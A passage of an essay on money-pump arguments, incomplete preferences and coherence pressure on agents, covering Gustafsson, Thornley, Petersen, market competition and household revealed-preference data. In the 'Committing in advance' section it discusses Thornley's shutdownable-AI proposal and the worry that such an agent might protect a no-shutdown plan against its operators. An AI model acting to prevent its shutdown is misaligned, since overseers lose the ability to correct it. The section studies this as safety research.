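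Gustafsson thinks resoluteness looks plausible only until someone explains how it works, and he rejects all six versions he distinguishes as answers to money-pump arguments. In the simplest version, the agent acts against its own preference. Mr S. prefers A for one cent to B, and that preference already takes account of everything he cares about, so refusing the offer means choosing what he considers worse. A defender could reply that Mr S. does better by following his plan than he would have done without one. Gustafsson considers this a reason to adopt the plan, but not a reason to follow it at the last offer, when the alternative is A for one cent, which Mr S. prefers.

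Mr S. might instead care about keeping to his plans, or about not being anyone's money pump. Then he could prefer "B, as planned" to "A for one cent, after breaking my plan", and refuse the trade without going against any preference. Gustafsson again objects that the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. An agent that revises its preferences to fit its plan also avoids the loss, but only by giving up the preferences at issue.

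These are objections to the claim that a resolute agent is rational. For predicting what a machine will do, it matters more whether anyone could build one that carries out its plans, and what resources that would take.

### Agents that can bind themselves

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) regards psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem for human beings. It describes a person as a series of Selves, one for each decision, who each judge only by what lies ahead. The Selves can cooperate if some rule out certain decisions in advance, or if later ones follow the recommendations of earlier ones, at least within limits.

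Gustafsson has two objections to ruling out decisions in advance. One is that a person who has adopted a plan still seems able to depart from it. The other is that if Mr S. could remove his later options, doing so would be an extra option at the start, which the original series of offers doesn't include. If we add that option, we can also give it a high enough cost to make it unattractive.

The objection about ability relies on how planning feels to people, so it is weak when applied to software. A program could execute a stored list of actions without comparing the options again, or give its money to another program that releases it only on fixed terms.

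The objection that binding costs money is better, but that cost also limits how much an exploiter can take. In the pump where Mr S. pays one cent at the start to keep A, suppose he could instead pay a tenth of a cent to bind himself to refuse all later offers. He would then get A for less, so he would have no reason to pay the exploiter. If binding cost two cents, he would still pay the exploiter. His loss is therefore at most the price of binding. Gustafsson's extended pump, which can take more than $1 million, would take at most a dollar from someone who could bind himself for a dollar.

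A machine built from the outset to carry out its plans avoids even that payment. Gustafsson could say that such a machine doesn't face the decision problem he described, because it can't accept the later offers. That would protect his conclusion about rationality, but it would also mean that his money pump doesn't work on the machine.

Resoluteness also takes more computation. Backward induction, or dynamic programming, lets an agent solve a long problem one decision at a time. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that any cooperation between the Selves (the agent at different decision points) breaks the condition this method depends on, so backward induction becomes at best an auxiliary tool. The agent may then have to compare whole plans, and even twenty yes-or-no offers allow more than a million possible series of answers.

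### Remembering what was turned down

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss through a milder form of resoluteness that Gustafsson describes, in which the agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. This wouldn't help Mr S., who does prefer to depart from his plan, but it would protect the woman who can't rank a career in nursing against one in music.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned a similar idea into a rule that an agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the woman has swapped nursing (A) for music (B), and someone then offers her A-minus, nursing at $10 less. She has turned down A, and A-minus is strictly worse than A, so she stays in music. She loses nothing by staying and goes against none of her preferences.

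Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose between Y and Z. At least one of them must be no worse than X, because otherwise the agent would have foreseen the problem and taken X. If Y is worse than X, the rule excludes Y and the agent has to take Z. This would go against a preference only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, so both options would be worse than X, which we have already ruled out.

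Thornley's rule also blocks the longer pump, in which the woman pays $10 at the start to keep her nursing post. She pays because she might otherwise turn down music at full pay and later accept it at $10 less. Under the rule, if she turns down music at full pay, she must also refuse it at $10 less, so she keeps nursing at full pay and has no reason to pay the $10 at the start.

Gustafsson concedes that a requirement to keep to such plans would block his argument for completeness, but he doubts that there is one. When the last offer arrives, music at full pay is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer nursing to music at $10 less, so accepting may not be irrational. But Thornley needs to show only that a capable agent could follow the rule, which prevents a loss without requiring the agent to give up anything it prefers.

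The rule requires the agent to remember options it has turned down. People discussing these arguments online have pointed out that the money pumps for completeness assume an agent with no memory. But the agent doesn't need to remember much. If the woman has turned down nursing at twenty different salaries, she needs to remember only the highest, because anything worse than nursing at a lower salary is also worse than nursing at the highest.

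Not knowing which offers will come is a bigger problem. Suppose she gives up her nursing post for one in music, and the music post unexpectedly disappears, leaving only nursing posts at lower pay. Every remaining option is worse than the one she gave up, so the rule excludes them all and she needs some other way to choose. But a loss that an agent couldn't foresee isn't evidence against its preferences.

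### Petersen's result

Petersen (2023) gives a more general proof in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. The woman who tosses a coin for each choice is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because she might end up with A-minus.

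Petersen's main results assume Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity. It excludes any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. He combines it with a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another available one, then anything it considers exactly as good as an eliminated option. Suppose someone prefers nursing to nursing at $10 less, finds teaching exactly as good as nursing at $10 less, and has no ranking of teaching against nursing. The usual rule would let her choose teaching, but Bradley's rule leaves only nursing at full pay.

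Petersen adds memory to this rule and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may pick any acceptable plan it can still carry out, unless that plan was strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. In the nursing example, the agent finds both A and B acceptable at the start and excludes A-minus because A is better. When it later has to choose between B and A-minus, it could accept either if it considered only those two, but the memory condition excludes A-minus.

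He then proves several results about agents that satisfy Suzumura's condition:

- If chance plays no part, the agent is unexploitable under Bradley's rule even when it looks no further than the next choice.
- If the agent plans ahead and uses the rule with memory, it is also opportunistic. This holds when chance plays a part, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
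- If the agent uses backward induction together with the rule with memory, it doesn't need that proviso. The result then covers cases such as a predictor who decides whether to put money in a box by forecasting what the agent will do afterwards.

Backward induction with Bradley's rule alone does not guarantee opportunism, so the agent also needs the memory. Petersen summarizes a related finding in a talk abstract, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*. Even if incomplete preferences contain no cycles, the standard choice rule and backward induction don't ensure that an agent's later choices fit its earlier plans.

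The proofs assume that preferences stay fixed, that there are finitely many plans, and that the agent has precise probabilities for everything it is uncertain about. These assumptions are demanding for a real agent, but the arguments for the axioms make similar ones. Under them, the result refutes the claim that every agent without a utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

### Whether the rule fills the gaps

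An agent with no preference between two goods is free to accept or refuse a swap, and its memory can determine which it does. Yudkowsky objected to Thornley that such an agent won't mind a swap, so an exploiter can move it in whichever direction completes the money pump. This holds if the agent accepts every swap it doesn't mind.

He also asked for a concrete example of an agent that has real power over its future, isn't an expected utility maximizer, and still avoids dominated strategies. Otherwise, he said, the counterexample might be no better than a rock, which avoids losses only because it has no preferences. An agent that collects fruit could be such an example. It prefers one basket to another only if the basket has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. It starts with five of each and accepts a swap that leaves it with four apples and eight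 bananas. If someone then offers it five apples and four bananas for that basket, it refuses, because it would end up with one banana fewer than it started with and no more apples. Unlike a rock, it will work to get any extra fruit it can, but it has no fixed rate of exchange between apples and bananas.

A more serious objection is that the rule in effect gives the woman the preferences she was supposed to lack. If she always refuses A-minus after giving up A, we could say that she now prefers B to A-minus. Thornley answers that this depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferring B only means choosing it reliably, she does now prefer it. But we might also expect someone who prefers B to take opportunities to make B more likely and A-minus less likely, and the rule doesn't require that.

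This answer can fail when the offers involve chance. Suppose that after taking the music post, B, she can exchange it for a coin toss that gives her A-minus on heads and returns B on tails. Thornley's rule allows her to accept, because the toss gives her B half the time and so isn't strictly worse than A. But she could have tossed her own coin at the start, keeping A on heads and taking B on tails, which would have given her the same chance of each career and $10 more on heads. To avoid this loss, she has to compare whole plans, including plans that use a coin, and consider any chance of getting A-minus, not only the certainty of it. Within this series of offers, she then behaves much as if she preferred B.

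She need not behave that way outside it. If she has never turned down A and is offered B or A-minus, she may take either. Petersen gives a similar test in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose she chooses among nursing, nursing with a $10 bonus, and music. She will never take nursing without the bonus, but she might take either of the others, so an observer could model her as finding those two equally good. She then chooses among nursing with the bonus, music, and music with the same bonus. If the observer were right, she would always take music with the bonus. But she may still take nursing with the bonus, so the model is wrong.

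However, the test requires a fresh start, and an agent with a long memory may get few fresh starts. Each refusal rules out some later options, so after enough refusals the agent might have few free choices left. This narrowing is called "trammelling". Thornley thinks it matters whether an agent must fill all the gaps in its preferences at once or fills them only gradually, after it has faced enough series of choices of the right kind.

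Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows what choices it will face, or has probabilities for them. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. It picked a plan freely and is carrying it out. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument rather than a proof.

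Petersen's formal results are about choices the agent did not foresee. If these bring no new options, the agent can still choose as freely as before among the options it originally found acceptable. If new options do appear, it can lose some of this freedom. For example, a woman who turns down nursing with a bonus for music, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap music for nursing without the bonus, has to refuse to avoid ending up with a worse option than the one she turned down. But Petersen proves that if options fall into groups so that the agent can compare any two options within a group and none across groups, it can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. Someone choosing among nursing, music and law would always keep at least three, the best in each field.

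The limit doesn't cover ordinary gaps. Petersen's proof requires that if an agent can compare one option with a second, and the second with a third, it can also compare the first with the third. The woman may well prefer music at $300,000 a year to nursing at $30,000, and she certainly prefers it to music at $31,000. She would then have to be able to compare nursing at $30,000 with music at $31,000, but she can't. The limit therefore applies only to gaps that no sum of money could bridge, and the proof doesn't show how far the others will close.

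### Committing in advance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once defended incomplete preferences with an example about pizza. An agent that keeps whichever topping it already has, anchovy or mushroom, never trades one for the other and so loses nothing. Four years later he changed his mind, arguing in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, because the agent could do better by committing to fill in its missing preferences.

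Suppose the woman keeps whatever she has unless she prefers the alternative, and a coin toss will decide her situation. On heads, she will have a badly paid nursing post and an offer of a music post that pays somewhat more. On tails, the two careers are swapped. She can't rank the two posts in either case, so she will stay in the badly paid one. If she commits before the toss to accept whichever offer she gets, she has the same even chance of each career and a higher salary in both.

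Wentworth and Lorell think of such an agent as a committee that acts only when all its members agree. One member might favour nursing and another music. Both would gain from a contract under which the committee sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as a gap in the committee's preferences survives small improvements to the options, the members could improve the contract further, so a committee that ends up with an undominated choice must have no such gaps left. *Why Not Subagents?* leaves open which filled-in preferences the contract will produce.

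Petersen replies that they assume an agent that sticks to a default and doesn't plan ahead. The woman in the example has four plans: refuse both offers, accept both, accept only the one after heads, or accept only the one after tails. Accepting both is better than refusing both. Accepting only the offer after heads guarantees a career in music, and accepting only the one after tails guarantees a career in nursing. She may be unable to rank either guaranteed career against an even chance of the two. A planner who uses Petersen's rule excludes refusing both, picks any of the other three plans, and carries it out. She gets the benefit of the contract without deciding whether music is better than nursing. Petersen says that no further commitment could be an improvement by her own standards, since her plan already avoids every loss she could foresee.

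Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete, so Petersen's proposal "frontloads all the trammelling". Petersen answers that the agent could have picked a different plan, and might do so if it faced the same choice again. They disagree about whether to judge the agent by what it does after picking a plan or by which plans it was free to pick.

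The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can switch off. Roughly, his proposed agent has no preference between futures in which someone presses its shutdown button at different times, so it has no reason to use resources to cause or prevent the press. Wentworth worries that such an agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button and then protect that plan against its operators. Petersen agrees that his own rule isn't enough to prevent this, but points out that Thornley's proposal has other requirements.

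Another participant in the discussion showed that an agent can have a preferential gap between final results and still choose firmly along the way. Suppose the woman can keep her nursing post, or take a music post that she can later exchange for a better-paid nursing post. Her present post is worse than the nursing post she could reach through music, so she takes the music post every time. She may then stay in music or go back to nursing. If the two careers stood for "button pressed" and "button not pressed", the agent would reliably change the state of the button, even though it had no preference between the final results.

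### What avoiding loss requires

The fruit collector example helps show how much of Wentworth's claim is right. Suppose the collector has five apples and five bananas, and knows it will be able to sell one apple for three bananas and then buy one apple for two bananas. Neither trade on its own gives it a basket it prefers. But if it refuses both, it keeps five of each, and if it accepts both, it ends up with five apples and six bananas. It therefore has to accept at least one trade to avoid missing a sure gain.

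The agent has less freedom when it faces more offers. Suppose it knows a long list of offers in advance, each to buy or sell one apple, and picks a plan that no other plan beats. Then there must be some price in bananas above which it always sells and never buys, and below which it always buys and never sells. Otherwise, it could change two of its answers and finish with the same number of apples and more bananas. Over the whole list, it therefore behaves like an agent that values an apple at a fixed number of bananas.

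So Wentworth is right that avoiding loss puts pressure on an agent's whole policy, meaning its answers to all the offers it might get. But this pressure doesn't determine the price. The collector could have picked a plan with a price of two bananas or three, and could pick differently for another list. It still has no preference between a basket with four apples and eight bananas and one with six apples and three bananas. An agent's policy can therefore look coherent while its ranking of single options remains incomplete.

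How coherent such an agent looks will depend on how much it plans at once. An agent that planned a lifetime of trades together would seem to exchange apples for bananas at one fixed rate for life. One that plans each day separately might buy an apple for three bananas today and be willing to sell it for two tomorrow. If it remembers what it started with, though, it will refuse the sale, because it would end up with as many apples as before and one banana fewer. It may still miss gains that it would have found by planning further ahead.

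An agent with foresight and a memory can leave options unranked without risking a sure loss, so completeness loses more support than the other axioms. This also weakens the arguments that assume completeness. Continuity never had a sure-loss argument to support it.

An agent can also keep preferences that violate part of transitivity without losing money. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but has no ranking of A against C. An exploiter might let it choose between A and C, hoping that it picks C and then pays a cent to move up to B and another to move up to A. If the agent looks ahead, it sees that picking C would lead to A at a cost of two cents, so it takes A at the start.

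The preference reversals in Allais's test are harder to keep without loss. Petersen's results don't cover them, because in uncertain cases he represents an agent by a set of rankings that each weight outcomes by their probabilities, and no such ranking fits the Allais answers. People who give those answers must either plan resolutely, which sometimes means refusing a guaranteed million that they want, or pay to avoid being offered it. Agents with strictly circular preferences, such as Mr S., are in the same position. Remembering what he has turned down protects Mr S. only if he is willing to act on that memory against his preference. Otherwise, he avoids the loss only if he can bind himself cheaply.

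## When a possible loss becomes an actual one

Gustafsson's money pumps show that an agent with incoherent preferences would lose something in some possible situation. Whether it actually loses anything depends on the offers it gets and on how it responds. To pump Mr S., the head of department has to know which post Mr S. would like next, have all three posts to give, and offer them in the right order.

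Mr S. also has to keep trading for his losses to continue. Levy cites the philosopher Schick's suggestion that after two trades Mr S. may "get the drift" and refuse any more. Refusing wouldn't undo the loss he has already taken. In the original story he starts as an assistant professor and pays $25 for each swap, so after two swaps he is a full professor who has paid $50 and would rather have his old post back. But he would lose nothing more, and an exploiter who wants a steady income would have to find someone else.

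The fee must also cover the exploiter's costs. If arranging a swap takes an hour that the head values at $30, a $25 fee leaves him $5 worse off each time, and he has no reason to begin. He can't charge more than the swap is worth to Mr S., because Mr S. won't pay it. So a pump run for profit works only if the agent values each swap at more than it costs the exploiter to arrange.

If an agent's preference is too weak for it to pay a whole coin, an exploiter can in theory ask it to accept a small chance of losing one instead. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that the exploiter needs a physical way to produce events with that probability, and for very small probabilities there may be none. In practice, running costs would usually stop the exploiter long before the probabilities became that small.

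### Exposure and margin

Two quantities determine how fast an agent loses money. Exposure is how often it meets the offers on which its inconsistency costs it something, and the margin is the fee it pays each time. If we count time in steps, with one offer per step, then on average

loss per step = exposure × margin.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by more than a cent, and judges every offer on its own. At each step a machine picks one of the six possible swaps (such as A for B) at random and offers it for one cent. When the agent holds A, only two of the six swaps are open to it, and it refuses B and accepts C. The same pattern holds for B and C, so on average the agent accepts one offer in six and loses a sixth of a cent per step. After every three trades it has its original item back and three cents less. After 6,000 steps it has paid about $10, although nobody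 was trying to exploit it.

An adversary who knew the agent's preferences would always offer a swap the agent would pay for. Exposure would rise from one sixth to one, and the agent would lose one cent per step, or $60 over the same period. The adversary could also raise the fee to the most the agent would pay.

An agent with a consistent ranking, which prefers A to B and both to C, pays at most two cents in either situation. If it starts with C, it may pay one cent for B and another for A. It then has its favourite item and refuses every further offer.

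Random offers become less dangerous as the number of options grows. Suppose there are 100 items, and the agent with circular preferences likes A, B and C better than the other 97. There are 9,900 possible swaps, and at any moment only one of them would move the agent around its circle, so it loses a cent about once every 9,900 steps. An adversary could still take a cent at every step. If the agent instead liked a fourth item, D, better than A, B and C, it would stop going round the circle as soon as it got D.

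AI Impacts allows that the pressure toward coherence may often be too weak to matter, and a loss of one cent in 9,900 steps would probably be such a case. But the same preferences can be expensive in a different environment, so an estimate of the pressure on an agent has to account for its environment as well as its preferences.

Lewis remarked that there aren't many sneaky Dutchmen around, meaning that agents rarely meet someone out to exploit them. Few people look for circular preferences, apart from experimenters who have played the exploiter in laboratories. The example with random offers shows that an agent can lose money even without an exploiter, though more slowly. Lewis himself thought the contradiction in the agent's opinions was irrational whether or not it was risky.

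### Inconsistent choices that no pump can exploit

The agent in the example loses money partly because it judges each offer on its own. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) examined what a pump requires besides inconsistency. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that an agent can be invulnerable even if its behaviour satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. Such an agent can also satisfy maximal opportunism, which roughly means that it doesn't pass up gains it could have had, so an inconsistent agent can be safe without refusing every trade.

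Remembering what it started with could protect the agent with circular preferences. After paying a cent to swap A for C, it would refuse to swap C for B, even though it prefers B to C, because it likes B less than A. It would therefore pay nothing more.

Cubitt and Sugden then identified two further conditions that restore ordinary consistency when combined with maximal opportunism. An agent that meets all three chooses as if it had a single ranking of its options. It also obeys the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom and also rules out the usual answers to Allais's test. Someone can therefore want to avoid every money pump and still reject one of the two conditions. Petersen later reached a similar conclusion about incomplete preferences.

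### Competition among traders

An exploiter's margin also depends on who else is selling. Suppose two heads of department both want to sell Mr S. his next post. If one asks for $25, the other can ask for $24, and they will keep undercutting each other until the fee barely covers the cost of arranging the swap. Mr S. still cycles through the same posts as often as before, but each cycle costs him much less.

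Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a result of this kind for consumers whose preferences may change over time. They assume competitive markets and time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of what someone consumes on one day doesn't depend on what they consume on another. Consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, however mistaken. Under these assumptions, no consumer in equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

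Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a man who has three units of food for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. On any day, he gives each later day half as much weight as the present one. His utility today is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts he eats on the three days and ln is the natural logarithm. Today, then, he gives the second and third days equal weight. But when tomorrow comes, his utility will be ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so he will care twice as much about the second day as about the third. He doesn't foresee this change.

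| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | With a single trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader first offers to even out the man's food over the last two days, in exchange for a little of the total. The man accepts because, by the weights he uses that day, he is no worse off. On the second day he wants more food right away, so he accepts another trade that reduces the total again. He ends up with less food on all three days, and the trader has kept about a third of a unit out of six.

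When traders compete, they exchange a unit of food on one day for a full unit on another. The man still reverses his first day's trade on the second day, but he ends up with what he had at the start. Competition has reduced the traders' margin to zero without making him more consistent. Even with a single trader, he would lose nothing if he correctly predicted his own later choices.

The theorem covers only preferences that change over time. Mr S.'s circular preferences don't change, although undercutting would also help him. The theorem also depends on low trading costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has costs, consumers might lose through a series of trades, but only if they are wrong about their own future behaviour. Competition can't remove a cost that isn't anyone's profit. If the one-cent fee in the random-offers example paid for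 handling the goods, no rival could undercut it, and the agent would keep losing a sixth of a cent per step.

Even without such costs, a consumer can end up worse off by his own standards. Suppose the man starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food. Laibson calculates that in a competitive market he will again end up with 3, 2 and 1, even if he foresees his own behaviour. He still has six units, so nobody has pumped him. But on each of the three days, he would have preferred the food he started with. On the first day, the extra half unit doesn't make up for having so little on the third. On the second day he has less to look forward to, and on the third he has less to eat. This loss doesn't appear in any fee, so exposure times margin doesn't include it.

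Competition also lowers only the prices that people compare. Laibson describes banks whose customers overlook extra charges when they open an account. Suppose an account costs the bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers pay $60 in charges they didn't expect, and the other half go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid them. Competition then pushes the advertised price down to $70, because the unexpected charges bring in an average of $30 per customer. The careless customers pay $130 in total, and the careful ones give up $80, counting their trouble.

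A rival bank could advertise an honest price of $100 and explain the other bank's charges. But customers who understood the explanation would do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the charges, so no bank profits from correcting the mistake. Customers who overlook the charges misjudge a price and may still have coherent preferences, but the example shows that a competitive market can leave a costly error uncorrected.

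Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, showed that a market can exploit people who buy a lottery because someone else had a good experience with it. Such a person would often buy a lottery with a 60% chance of winning $1 and a 40% chance of losing $10, because most previous buyers had won. The market exploits these people through speculative trade in an asset that has no value of its own.

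### How inconsistent shoppers are

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) estimated how much an exploiter could take from ordinary households. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 one month, and the prices swap the next month. A shopper buys one apple and two bananas in the first month, and two apples and one banana in the second. Each month she spends $5, although the other month's basket would have cost only $4. Her first choice suggests she prefers the basket with more bananas, and her second suggests the opposite.

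An exploiter could buy each basket in the month when it costs $4 and sell it to her in the month when she pays $5 for it. He would make $2 from her total spending of $10, so her money pump index is 20%. For a longer cycle of n purchases, in which she buys basket xₖ at prices pₖ, the index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ],

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p.

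Echenique and colleagues applied the index to checkout records of 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They added up each household's food purchases over four-week periods, which gave 26 baskets per household. Of these households, 396 made choices that contradicted each other at least once. For all but one of the 396, comparing two periods was enough to show a contradiction.

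The amounts were small. A typical violation had an index of about 6%, or $12.80 a month for a household spending the average $213 a month on food, and few households had a typical violation above 10%. The index was higher for smaller households and for older, poorer and less educated ones.

Some of these violations may not be real. The researchers used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less with coupons. The researchers tested whether price errors of that size could explain the violations and could not rule this out for any violation. Their test is biased toward this result, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its estimated size before even 5% of the violations were too large for price errors to explain.

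A household could also look consistent in the data without having any settled preferences. When the researchers simulated households that spent the same budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 contradicted themselves. Grocery purchases also don't test the independence axiom, because shoppers choose between baskets of food rather than lotteries.

Echenique and colleagues call their exploiter "a fictional character". To collect the $12.80 a month, a real one would have to predict what a household would buy, get the food in a different month, store it and deliver it. This would probably cost more than it earned.

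The exploiter would also have to find a profitable cycle among the roughly 4 × 10²⁵ that 26 baskets allow. He needs only one good trading plan, which is much easier to find than the mean or median index over all the cycles is to calculate. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed, in a comment on the paper, that calculating the mean or median is computationally hard and so impractical for large data sets.

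### Waste without an exploiter

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, consider an exploiter who supplies every basket the shopper wants but buys the baskets in the cheapest possible order. They call his profit the total money pump. In the example with apples and bananas it is $2, because he can buy both baskets for $8 instead of $10. They point out that his best plan can be found with optimal transport, the mathematics of problems such as matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest total cost. Here the exploiter matches baskets to prices. They also cite a result from Allen and Rehbeck that linear programming, a standard method, can calculate an equivalent measure of waste.

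They also prove that, if the shopper's satisfaction adds up from month to month, the total money pump equals the least she must have overspent, whatever her tastes. She could have bought the same two baskets for $8 in the opposite order. If nobody exploits her, the extra $2 goes to the shops, but she still loses it. So the households in the supermarket data may have lost money even if nobody exploited them.

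The measure can also make a shopper look more wasteful than she is, because to save the $2 she would have to know next month's prices or be able to store fruit. It also counts some consistent choices as wasteful. Suppose someone buys two loaves at $2 each after payday, and one loaf at $1 when she is nearly out of money. She could have saved $1 by buying two loaves when they were cheap and one when they were expensive. But if she had only $1 when bread was cheap, her choices don't contradict each other, and the index used by Echenique and colleagues would not count them as a violation.

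Lanier and colleagues also show that an exploiter who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs makes as much per period, in the long run, as one who can foresee every price and purchase. For example, if each set of prices and each basket comes up half the time, he can buy baskets with more bananas whenever bananas are cheap and store them until the shopper wants them. He could therefore do without the detailed predictions that most money pumps require, provided that the pattern of prices and purchases stays stable and he can hold enough stock.

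The same losses can also come from coherent preferences combined with mistaken beliefs. Lanier and colleagues show how to recover the preferences of a shopper who chooses well given what she believes prices to be, even if she is wrong about them, provided that her mistaken prices follow the same overall pattern as the real ones. The shopper who buys more bananas in the month when they cost $2 may be going by last month's prices, when they cost $1. If so, she could stop the waste by reading the price labels, without changing her preferences.

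## When an agent revises its own preferences

Mr S. might decide to change his preferences after paying three cents to end up in the post he started with. Self-revision is the most direct way for a loss to make an agent coherent, because it needs neither a trainer nor a competitor. But the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo doubt that coherence arguments apply to an agent's behaviour in a way that would give the agent anything to revise.

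### Whether there is anything to revise

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah shows how to construct a utility function that any given behaviour maximizes. He starts from an agent's policy, meaning a complete list of what it would do after every possible history of the world. He then writes down a utility function for that policy:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

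The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step and would get less under any other policy. This construction works for a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that takes its actions from a random list. None of them seems to want anything, and it's hard to say what it would mean to exploit them.

The theorem rules out little behavior in this setting. If an agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, it has no lotteries to compare, and the axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories. An observer can always construct such a ranking by placing the history that happened above all the others.

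In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo argues that the difficulty arises because the axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, while behaviour is a series of choices. To apply them to behaviour, we have to decide what counts as an outcome, and he considers two definitions.

If outcomes are whole histories, Shah's construction applies and no behaviour is incoherent, not even a traveller's expensive round trip.

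If outcomes are snapshots of the world at one instant, the round trip looks like a waste only if we ignore the differences between the snapshots before and after it. The traveller comes back older and remembers the journey, and the axioms don't determine which of these differences to ignore. Snapshots also exclude some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but no single moment need contain enough information to settle whether she succeeded. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in these two definitions, although he stood by the broad argument.

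Grace answered that the pressure acts on the preferences inside the agent, which can differ even when behaviour is the same. Her example is two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the time together. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple settles the argument. A twitching robot might contain a similar conflict. If it can notice and correct the conflict, it will start to behave differently, even though its twitching already maximized some utility function.

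She illustrates which behaviour becomes more likely with an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it revises its preferences, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin, although either result could be coherent. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays has no conflict to resolve, so it has no internal pressure to change.

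Grace also expects agents that reform their preferences to pursue their goals more forcefully, because they stop undoing their own work. For example, a company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans wastes much of its effort starting and cancelling projects.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah replied that she had misunderstood his objection, which was to inferring that an agent cares about anything from the fact that it is intelligent. He thinks the argument for coherence works if we assume that the agent cares about something fairly simple. Grace then distinguished weak goals, where an agent has some drive toward something at least sometimes, from strong goals, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The two agreed that an agent with weak goals has a reason to develop strong ones, and that they didn't know how powerful this force is. Grace suspects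 that it doesn't act on systems with no goals. It might become substantial as soon as a system has faint goals, or only when the system is already close to coherent.

Ngo didn't know what it meant for a real agent to have the preferences Grace described, though he didn't think her claim was false. In a footnote, she had suggested that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. Ngo thought this definition was open to Shah's objection because it again relies on behaviour.

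Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. We can prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't make health points a good guide to human health. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that a proof that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that this could help with such decisions, but not with designing an artificial liver.

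His objection is weaker when an agent stores its preferences explicitly. A shopping program might contain a table that lists, for each pair of products, which one to choose. Whether that table contains a cycle doesn't depend on how an observer describes the program's purchases. If a system has no such table, someone must decide what counts as a preference and which differences between situations matter before we can measure how fast the system is becoming coherent.

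### Noticing the inconsistency

An agent that has preferences in Grace's sense may still never reform them, because it must first meet the four conditions from AI Impacts. The first is the ability to detect that its preferences are inconsistent.

Suppose the shopping program ranks 100 products pair by pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons. If it has all the results in a table, it can check their consistency almost instantly by counting how many others each product beats. In a consistent ranking, the best product beats 99 others, the next beats 98, and so on down to zero. If any two products have the same count, the table contains a cycle.

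An agent without a table has to produce the comparisons first. A person who took ten seconds over each would need almost 14 hours. She could save time by testing a few products at random, but she would probably miss rare inconsistencies. Suppose she ranks the products consistently, except that she prefers the worst to the best. That comparison forms a cycle with each of the 98 products in between. But there are 161,700 ways to choose three products out of 100, so a random test of three would reveal a cycle only once in 1,650 tries on average.

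The agent must also have some tendency to examine itself. Grace suggests this tendency may be quite separate from how consistent an agent's evaluations are. Her house-tidying machine could have a few reflexes that work against each other and never look for the conflict.

More intelligent agents should be better at detecting incoherence in their own preferences. Shah sets out an argument that humans shouldn't expect to notice an incoherence in a superintelligent agent, because if we could notice it, so could the agent. But he adds that the agent might not fix it because doing so wouldn't be worthwhile.

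### Whether the loss is worth the trouble

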